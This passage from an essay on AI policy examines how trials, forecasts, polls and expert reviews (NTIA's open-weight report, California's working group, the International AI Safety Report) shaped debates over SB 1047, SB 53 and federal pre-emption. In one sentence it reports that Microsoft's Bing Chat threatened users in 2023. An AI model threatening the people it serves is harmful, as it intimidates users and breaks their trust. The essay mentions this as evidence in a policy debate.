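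The researchers attribute the change in the range of forecasts to the trial result and to forecasters seeing one another's predictions, but the study's design cannot separate the two effects. People often move towards the group's view when they learn what others think, even without new evidence. The loss of the 12 forecasters who dropped out could also have changed the range. To isolate the effect of the trial, the researchers would have had to show some forecasters only the result and others only the predictions.

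Forecasts made before the result suggest that such trials can only partly settle disagreements about outbreak risk. A quarter of the forecasters put the risk at 0.005% or less and a quarter put it at 1% or more, a 200-fold range. Among the 15 who predicted the trial best, the corresponding figures were 0.01% and 0.725%, a range of more than 70-fold. These 15 were about equally right about what novices could do in a laboratory, so they must have disagreed largely about other matters, presumably including how many people would attempt an attack and how often laboratories have accidents.

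The forecasters did think novices' skill mattered. Parry and colleagues asked them to imagine a repeat of the trial in 2026 in which 25% of novices with models succeeded, compared with 5% of those without. The median estimate of the outbreak risk was then 0.7%, up from the original 0.3%. If half of the novices succeeded, it was 1.3%.

These answers provide an estimate of how large an uplift would matter, which Active Site's trial lacked. The confidence interval for the trial's main result had an upper limit of a 2.62-fold increase, which excludes a fivefold one. The result was therefore conclusive for models from mid-2025 for an official who shared the panel's view and would act only if the outbreak risk doubled. A repeat trial of the same size would have a better than 90% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 25%.

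The panel did not expect such a rise soon. The median forecast was that 7% of novices with models would succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11% in a 2030 repeat. For 2026, half of the forecasters gave figures between 6% and 7.5%, a narrow range given that four successes among 77 people are compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 13%. They may have relied too heavily on the one result they had all just seen.

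A study can narrow a dispute when the people who disagree say beforehand what each possible result would mean to them. This is partly why Active Site wanted the forecasts. But the forecasters also had less to lose by changing their minds than the two sides of the export control dispute.

### Rival polls on SB 1047

In 2024, California's legislature debated SB 1047, a bill that would have required the developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. Both sides commissioned polls to show that voters agreed with them. The lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, which co-sponsored the bill, found 77% support in May. The AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours regulation, ran a series of polls, starting with its *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) on 9 July. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill, and its pollster reported the opposite result in *California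 Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024).

The AI Policy Institute then wrote a poll with Dean Ball, a critic of the bill who worked at George Mason University's Mercatus Center. The institute published the results as *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*. Each of the three polls in the table had about 1,000 respondents, all recruited online.

| Poll | What respondents read | Support | Oppose | Not sure or neutral |
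| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Policy Institute, 9 July | The bill requires safety tests and makes developers liable for catastrophic harm if they failed to take precautions. Supporters fear cyberattacks and biological weapons. Opponents accuse them of "fear mongering" and say red tape will drive companies away and hurt small and open-source developers most. | 59% | 20% | 22% |
| Rosenblatt, for the Chamber, 9–12 August | A new state agency will determine "how AI models can be developed". Small startups could pay tens of millions of dollars in fines for not carrying out orders from "state bureaucrats". Some say companies will leave and take jobs with them. | 28% | 46% | 26% |
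| AI Policy Institute and Ball, 13–14 September | The bill requires safety protocols and audits, creates a state board and lets the attorney general sue. Opponents say it could centralise power and harm open-source AI. Supporters fear cyberattacks and biological weapons. | 62% | 25% | About 13% |

Support was 31 points lower in the Chamber's poll than in the July poll a month earlier. Sampling error can't explain a gap that large. The stated margins were 5.2 points for the July poll and 3.09 points for the Chamber's. The Chamber's figure is exactly the margin for a simple random sample of 1,005 people, but its poll used an online panel, which is not a simple random sample.

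The Chamber's question gave no argument in favour of the bill and didn't mention safety. It was also misleading about who would pay. According to The American Prospect, a liberal magazine, the bill covered only developers that spent more than $100 million on training a model, which was more than the estimated cost of any known model. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, called the question a "push poll", meaning one designed to persuade, and said it described "a made-up bill no one is authoring". A Democratic strategist with no connection to the bill was surprised that such a question had produced only 46% opposition. The Chamber replied that it had taken the wording from the bill's text on financial penalties, which might explain the mention of fines but not the lack of arguments for the bill.

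The Chamber's respondents had also just read that AI could bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million jobs. People asked about a regulation right after reading this are likely to think first of the investment and jobs it might put at risk. The Chamber then had the result reported in a Politico newsletter shortly before the final votes, but did not at first publish the full questions.

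The AI Policy Institute's July question gave both sides' arguments, and the same strategist considered its wording much fairer. But the institute is hardly neutral. It says on its website that its role is to "both gauge and shape public opinion", and it calls on politicians to regulate aggressively. Its July question also left out the proposed state agency, one of the bill's less popular parts. When respondents considered the agency separately, 53% supported it and 13% opposed it, compared with 74% and 5% for requiring safety measures. Since far more people supported the agency than opposed it, mentioning it in the main question would probably not have reversed the result.

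The joint poll is the best evidence of what Californians thought, because a critic of the bill had agreed to the wording. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, a supporter's account, presents the poll as a reply to the opponents' poll, whereas the AI Policy Institute says it followed criticism of earlier polls showing wide support. The joint poll found 62% support, close to the July figure but below the 70% the institute had found on its own in late August. The institute's own wording may therefore have inflated support by several points, but the Chamber's wording seems to have reduced it by much more.

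Comparing these polls doesn't exactly isolate the effect of wording, because they took place on different dates and the Chamber offered a "neutral" option where the AI Policy Institute offered "not sure". A pollster could settle the matter cheaply by randomly splitting one sample in half and giving each half one of the two wordings.

Opinions in the joint poll were also fairly soft, so the supporters' 37-point lead was not a firm mandate. After further arguments from both sides, 54% agreed more with the supporters and 28% with the opponents. When the pollsters named prominent people on each side, including Elon Musk in favour and Nancy Pelosi against, the split was 48% to 33%, a lead of 15 points. These were different questions, so the results do not show that individuals changed their minds.

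### How politicians used the polls

The legislature passed the bill despite the Chamber's poll. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it about two weeks after the joint poll, even though the AI Policy Institute's polls had shown support for it. In July, 52% of respondents had wanted him to sign it and 14% had wanted a veto. The July poll also suggests a reason why he could ignore them at little political risk. Of those polled, 47% said their own representative's support for the bill would make no difference to their vote.

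Legislators cited public opinion when it supported their positions. In August 2024, California Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who already supported AI regulation, told KQED that it was "polling at astronomical rates" and "so we're going to do it". She was apparently talking about a bill on algorithmic discrimination, not SB 1047, and the quotation does not identify a poll.

The polls also had different results on which level of government should regulate AI. Rosenblatt found that 51% of likely voters thought AI policy was best addressed at the federal level and 25% at the state level. In the joint poll, 47% wanted California to take the lead if Congress did nothing, while 34% thought only the federal government should regulate. These results are compatible, because someone can prefer a federal law and still want a state law if there isn't one. But each side could cite one of them as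 a verdict on SB 1047.

### Polling on federal pre-emption

The same ambiguity matters nationally because Congress has been considering a law that would override state AI laws (federal pre-emption). In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). Republicans kept trying to block state laws, and on 11 December President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge them in court.

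Six days before the order, the campaign group Demand Progress published a poll of 2,257 likely voters. It found that 56% of Democrats and 62% of independents wanted Democratic leaders in Congress to work to block the Republican policy, according to Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks*. House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries had said earlier that week that the issue "hasn't been brought to the leadership level yet", and the group used the poll to press him to take a position. If the poll question named the Republicans, as that account suggests, some respondents may have been expressing party loyalty more than a view on state laws.

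Fox News, which had no bill to promote, got a less clear-cut result in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026). For this poll, a Democratic and a Republican polling firm interviewed 1,002 registered voters in May 2026, choosing them at random from a national voter file instead of an online panel. Asked to choose a priority, 80% preferred protecting the public interest and 19% preferred promoting innovation. But only 39% thought state governments should have a great deal of responsibility for AI, compared with 51% for the federal government and 54% for the technology industry. Respondents could choose more than one, so the 39% does not measure support for state laws, and the other 61% did not necessarily favour overriding them.

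By late 2026, Congress faced a more specific choice than either poll had asked about. The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would originally have barred states from imposing new duties on AI developers in three areas. In November, one of its sponsors proposed making the federal rules a minimum instead, so that stricter state laws would still apply. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the question passes in January to a House with a Democratic majority. Most voters oppose "blocking" state laws, but that does not show whether they want a federal minimum, or who should decide when a state law counts as stricter.

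## Evidence reviews written to a government deadline

Politicians who can't wait for a new study can ask experts to review existing ones. The reviewers read published trials, tests and forecasts, usually invite comments from companies and the public, and report by a fixed date. They can cover a much wider question than a single experiment can, but they collect no new data, so their conclusions can't be firmer than the studies available at the deadline.

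When those studies are inconclusive, the advice depends on who bears the burden of proof. Suppose the only relevant trial found no significant uplift but could not rule out a doubling of novices' success rate. Even if they all describe the trial accurately, reviewers who think a government must prove harm before it restricts a product will advise against restricting the model, while those who think a developer must prove safety before release will advise restricting it.

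### Marginal risk

President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 gave the Commerce Department 270 days to report on the risks and benefits of open-weight models. The work went to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on telecommunications policy. NTIA requested public comments in *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models With Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), published on 26 February, 119 days into the 270-day period.

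A day later, 25 researchers proposed a method for judging the answers. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, argued that the relevant quantity is marginal risk. A model that explains how a virus spreads adds little if an encyclopedia explains it equally well. They asked anyone who claims that open-weight models enable a particular misuse to work through six steps:

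1. Describe the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Give evidence that open models add to the risk, after taking those defences into account.
5. Consider how easily defenders could adapt to the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the method to two threats. They judged the marginal risk of open models low for software that finds security flaws automatically, because attackers had used such tools for years and defenders could use them too. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because users can adapt an open image model to depict a specific person and run it on a phone, and no developer can stop them. The method therefore does not always favor open models.

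The conclusion about security flaws has held up poorly. It rested on the stated assumption that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders. Two years later, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because of its ability to find such flaws.

Kapoor and colleagues also used the six steps to grade seven earlier studies of misuse, and found six of them incomplete. They added that an incomplete study isn't necessarily wrong, but is insufficient by itself to show that open models increase the risk. Someone still has to decide what to do in the meantime, and a reader who wants proof before any restriction will take "insufficient evidence" as a reason to do nothing. In a footnote, they cited RAND's exercise and OpenAI's test of GPT-4 as finding that language models do not significantly increase access to the information needed for a biological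 attack. This fairly describes the p-values, but neither study ruled out smaller gains.

They also acknowledged that the method can't show whether releasing a model is wise, because it doesn't weigh the risks against the benefits, and that it covers only threats someone has already thought of.

### How NTIA used the 2024 studies

NTIA received 332 comments. Many companies and campaign groups, including Meta, Microsoft, Mozilla and the US Chamber of Commerce, urged it to focus on marginal risk. NTIA adopted this approach in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), which it published on 30 July, 274 days after the order.

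NTIA counted a risk as marginal only if it met three conditions. The risk had to be greater with open weights than with closed ones. It had to be greater than the risk from other technologies, such as search engines, and from smaller AI models. And it had to come from future models and add to the risk from those already released, because nobody can recall weights that people have downloaded.

The third condition makes sense for a decision about the next model, but it can hide a gradual increase in risk. Suppose each new open model raises novices' success rate by 2 percentage points over the previous one, and the government would act on a rise of 5 points. After ten releases the rate would be 20 points higher, although no single release had reached the 5-point threshold. NTIA warned that the existence of one unsafe model does not make it wise to release another, but it did not set a fixed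 baseline that would have prevented this problem.

In its discussion of biological and chemical weapons, NTIA cited RAND's final report three times, but never for its main result. It cited the report to support the statements that chatbots can provide information with both good and harmful uses and that the added risk compared with search engines "remains unclear", and for a warning that earlier tests may not cover every model. NTIA's notes to that discussion do not cite OpenAI's study.

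NTIA described the risk as unclear, but a few paragraphs later it claimed that no current model, open or closed, offers uplift on these tasks compared with the internet. The endnote to that claim gives no supporting study. It cites only AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, as a possible counterexample. Neither RAND's exercise nor OpenAI's test could support so strong a claim.

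### From thin evidence to monitoring

NTIA considered restricting, monitoring and promoting open weights. It found too little evidence to show either that restrictions were justified or that they never would be, and recommended monitoring.

That recommendation doesn't follow from the evidence alone. NTIA wrote that restrictions would impose substantial burdens and "should require significant evidence of risk". It set no comparable requirement for continued release, so the burden of proof fell on those who wanted restrictions. NTIA's fact sheet makes the preference for open release more obvious by presenting the recommendations as "in support of" making powerful models widely available (NTIA, 2024).

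NTIA had reasonable arguments for its choice. Open weights let outside researchers study a model, so a ban would cut off some of the evidence that officials lacked. A ban could also drive investment abroad, and would do little if other countries kept releasing similar models. But the government can't undo a release, although it can lift a restriction later. NTIA recognised that evidence justifying a restriction might arrive only after people had downloaded the model, because most research concerned models that were already public.

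NTIA proposed watching closed models for early warning. Officials would measure the "policymaking runway", its term for the time between a leading closed model gaining an ability and an open model matching it. Among the commenters, the Center for AI Policy estimated this time at about a year and a half and the company Unlearn.AI at six months to a year, while Meta thought no general estimate was possible. The estimates from 2026 described earlier are mostly between four and eight months. NTIA's review took nine months, so if a closed model gained an ability on the day a president ordered such a review, anyone could be able to download an open model that matched it before the review was finished.

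NTIA also wanted the government to decide in advance which findings would make it act. An appendix gives an example grid, with one axis for the training a person would need to make a weapon with a model's help and the other for how hard the materials are to obtain. If someone with a specialised master's degree could do it using materials sold without legal restrictions, the government would consider restricting either the models or the materials. NTIA stressed that the grid was only an example. A trial like Active Site's would be far more useful to an official with such a grid, because the official would already know how to respond to a given success rate.

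### What became of the monitoring

NTIA admitted that the government did not yet have the capacity to monitor many of the risks. The government had less than six months to build that capacity before President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell observed in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that the revocation also put in doubt the US AI Safety Institute and a proposed Commerce Department rule that would have required developers to report on their models and computing power.

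The institute continued under a new name, CAISI, and later measured how far Chinese open-weight models lagged behind American closed ones. NTIA had asked for this measurement, among others, but the Trump administration ordered it for the sake of competition with China. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also made encouraging open-weight models a goal, which NTIA had declined to recommend outright.

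No agency appears to have published the list of risks, warning signs and thresholds that NTIA recommended, so officials have CAISI's estimates of the lag but no agreed figure at which they would have to act. Unlike NTIA's advice not to restrict, which required no action, its advice to monitor depended on a later government.

### California's working group

Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, writing that regulation "must be based on empirical evidence and science". Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress from California had urged a veto, partly because they saw little scientific evidence that advanced models could cause mass casualties. Newsom also objected that the bill covered only the most expensive models, regardless of how they were used.

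He then asked a group of academics to recommend a better approach. They published their answer, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), on 17 June 2025, 261 days after the veto. They had released a draft in March and revised it after public comments, according to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025).

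o3's results on the virology test and Anthropic's stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4 both came out during those three months, so a review due in the spring would have missed them. In the final version, the working group wrote that the evidence that models could help people make weapons had grown since March.

The California working group offered a framework instead of a draft law, as Fisher Phillips' *California Unveils Landmark AI Policy Blueprint* explains. National Law Review's *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework* (2025) summarises the group's approach as "trust but verify", with more transparency, reporting of harmful incidents, and rules whose thresholds can change with the technology. MLex's *California working group releases report on frontier AI policy* (2025) also lists whistleblower protection. The group also favoured independent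 outside assessment.

### What the California report changed

Newsom signed SB 53, a new law on advanced AI, exactly a year after his veto. It follows most of the working group's recommendations, but the vetoed bill had already contained versions of all of them:

| Recommendation | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Transparency about safety | Developers publish a safety plan | Large developers publish a safety framework, and developers publish a report with each new frontier model |
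| Incident reporting | To the attorney general within 72 hours | To the state's emergency services office, normally within 15 days |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes |
| Independent assessment | Yearly audit from 2026 | No audit required, but large developers must disclose their use of outside assessors |
| Adaptable thresholds | A state agency could update the bill's definitions | A state agency recommends updates to the legislature every year |

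SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm and to be able to shut a model down. The legislature left these duties out of SB 53, which mostly requires developers to publish their plans, follow them and report incidents. It also left out mandatory independent assessment, although the working group had supported outside scrutiny.

According to a website about CalCompute, the public computing cluster that SB 53 lays the groundwork for, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* informed the law's final provisions, including CalCompute. The dates don't support this for CalCompute, which was in SB 1047 and in early versions of SB 53 months before the working group finished the report.

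The evidence of influence is better for the transparency and incident-reporting rules. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, added them to SB 53 in July 2025, three weeks after the final report, and presented them as a response to it. The text of the law also mentions the working group. This is fairly close to instrumental use in Weiss's sense. However, Wiener had wanted similar rules in 2024, so the working group probably did more to make them acceptable to Newsom than to persuade Wiener. Industry opposition had also weakened, and Anthropic endorsed the bill before the final votes, so the group's effect on the outcome is hard to separate from these other changes.

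### The International AI Safety Report

The governments at the 2023 Bletchley summit commissioned a much broader review of the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs it. The latest edition is *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). Twenty-nine countries, the United Nations, the OECD and the European Union each nominated a member of its advisory panel, but the more than 100 experts who wrote the report had the final say over its content.

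| Edition | Published | Context |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interim report | May 2024 | Seoul summit |
| First full report | January 2025 | Paris summit |
| First update, on capabilities and risks | October 2025 | Between summits |
| Second update, on safeguards | November 2025 | Between summits |
| Second full report | 3 February 2026 | India summit |

The experts' view of biological risk changed as new studies appeared. In the interim edition, they wrote that the few studies available did not give clear evidence of uplift beyond what the internet provides. This was more careful than NTIA's claim, two months later, that there was none. In the 2026 edition, they reported that several companies had added safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices. The tests had not proved that the help was dangerous, but they had shifted the burden of proof to reviewers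 who thought it was not.

The yearly schedule soon proved too slow. The experts finished writing the first full report on 5 December 2024. Later that month, OpenAI announced test results for o3 that were much better than those of earlier models, and Bengio had to add a note about them before publication in January. Two shorter updates followed in late 2025 because important changes in AI could occur within months or even weeks. They covered fewer topics, which made them quicker to write, but the underlying studies still took time, and reviewing them added further delay.

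The experts make no specific policy recommendations, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* (2026), whereas NTIA and the California group had to say what policy should be. This probably helps governments with very different policies to support the same text. It also makes the report's influence hard to trace, because there are no such recommendations for governments to accept or reject.

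The clearest use of the International AI Safety Report has been as a common starting point for talks. Its organisers said in a press release (2026) that the findings would inform discussions at the India summit. But sharing a summary of the evidence did not lead governments to agree on policy. At the Paris summit, two weeks after the first full report came out, US Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety, and the United States and Britain both declined to sign the final declaration. The United States had a representative on the advisory panel for that edition but reportedly declined to back the next one. Neither episode involved a public challenge to a particular finding, and governments that disliked the report's emphasis could ignore it.

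### The dispute over waiting for evidence

The International AI Safety Report calls the underlying problem the "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early may adopt measures that turn out to be useless or unnecessary, but if it waits for strong evidence, it may be too late to prevent harm. One Giant Leap's *The AI evidence dilemma* attributes this partly to the technology moving faster than the evidence. One way to ease the dilemma is to agree on a response before the evidence arrives, as companies do with safety thresholds and NTIA suggested with its grid.

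The best-known case for evidence-based AI policy is a 2024 statement by Bommasani and 16 co-authors. They did not oppose all regulation without proof, but they wanted a high standard of evidence for a risk before a government adopts a "highly committal" policy to address it. They also called for research on the marginal risk of AI for each type of threat, and for a plan linking policy responses to possible future conditions.

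Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI, has taken a harder line. He wrote that governments should depart from existing regulation only once they understand AI's marginal risks. Such a rule could postpone new regulation indefinitely, because studies of current models will always leave the risks of the next ones uncertain.

Casper and colleagues replied that high standards of proof favour inaction, because the available evidence is a biased sample of the risks. Companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on its causes. Some harms are also much harder to measure than others, and a record without accidents is weak evidence about the risk of a rare disaster. The space shuttle Challenger, for example, flew nine successful missions before it exploded on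 its tenth.

Casper and colleagues also pointed to industries that had asked for more research in order to delay regulation. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, later wrote that "a demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay". Casper and colleagues noted that five of the 2024 statement's 17 authors had ties to companies that AI regulation might affect, and had not disclosed those ties in the statement.

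The conflict of interest is a good reason to read the statement carefully, but it doesn't make the argument wrong. Two of the five, Fei-Fei Li and Percy Liang, later helped lead or advise the California working group, whose recommendations preceded a new law. The historical comparison is also selective. The feared harm was real for both tobacco and climate change, and a fair test of early action would include cases where it wasn't.

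The stronger part of the reply is its distinction between substantive and process rules. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, for instance by banning the release of some models. Process rules govern how developers work, for instance by making them register models, assess risks and report incidents. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can be a reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they see it as a reason to adopt process rules, because those rules produce the missing evidence. They list 15 process rules, and by their count in February 2025 the European Union had fully adopted nine, while the United States and Britain had each adopted one, a government AI institute.

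The earlier value-of-information example supports this reasoning, because information was valuable there even though a restriction was not yet worth its cost. A reporting rule would be justified if the information it produced was worth more than the rule cost. But Casper and colleagues mostly assume that this condition holds. They call the downside of a registration rule "practically negligible" without estimating its cost, and a badly designed rule could generate a lot of paperwork that nobody uses.

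By mid-2025, the two sides had moved closer together. That July, Bommasani and his co-authors published a new version of their argument in *Science*, *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, writing that policy should speed up the production of evidence as well as follow it. The three new co-authors since 2024, Jennifer Chayes, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Scott Singer, were all leaders of the California report. SB 53, which consists mainly of process rules, is close to what both sides could accept.

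They still disagree about how much proof a substantive rule needs. Open-weight models are the hardest case, because a report filed after release can't help anyone recall the model. A process rule would help there only if it required developers to test a model and disclose the results before publishing its weights. NTIA had suggested that the government set criteria for such tests, but the suggestion lapsed with the rest of its plan.

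Someone also has to judge when the evidence is strong enough. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) would give a leading role to NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences. The conference has the technical expertise, but Casper and colleagues would probably question its independence. By their count, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers accepted there in 2023.
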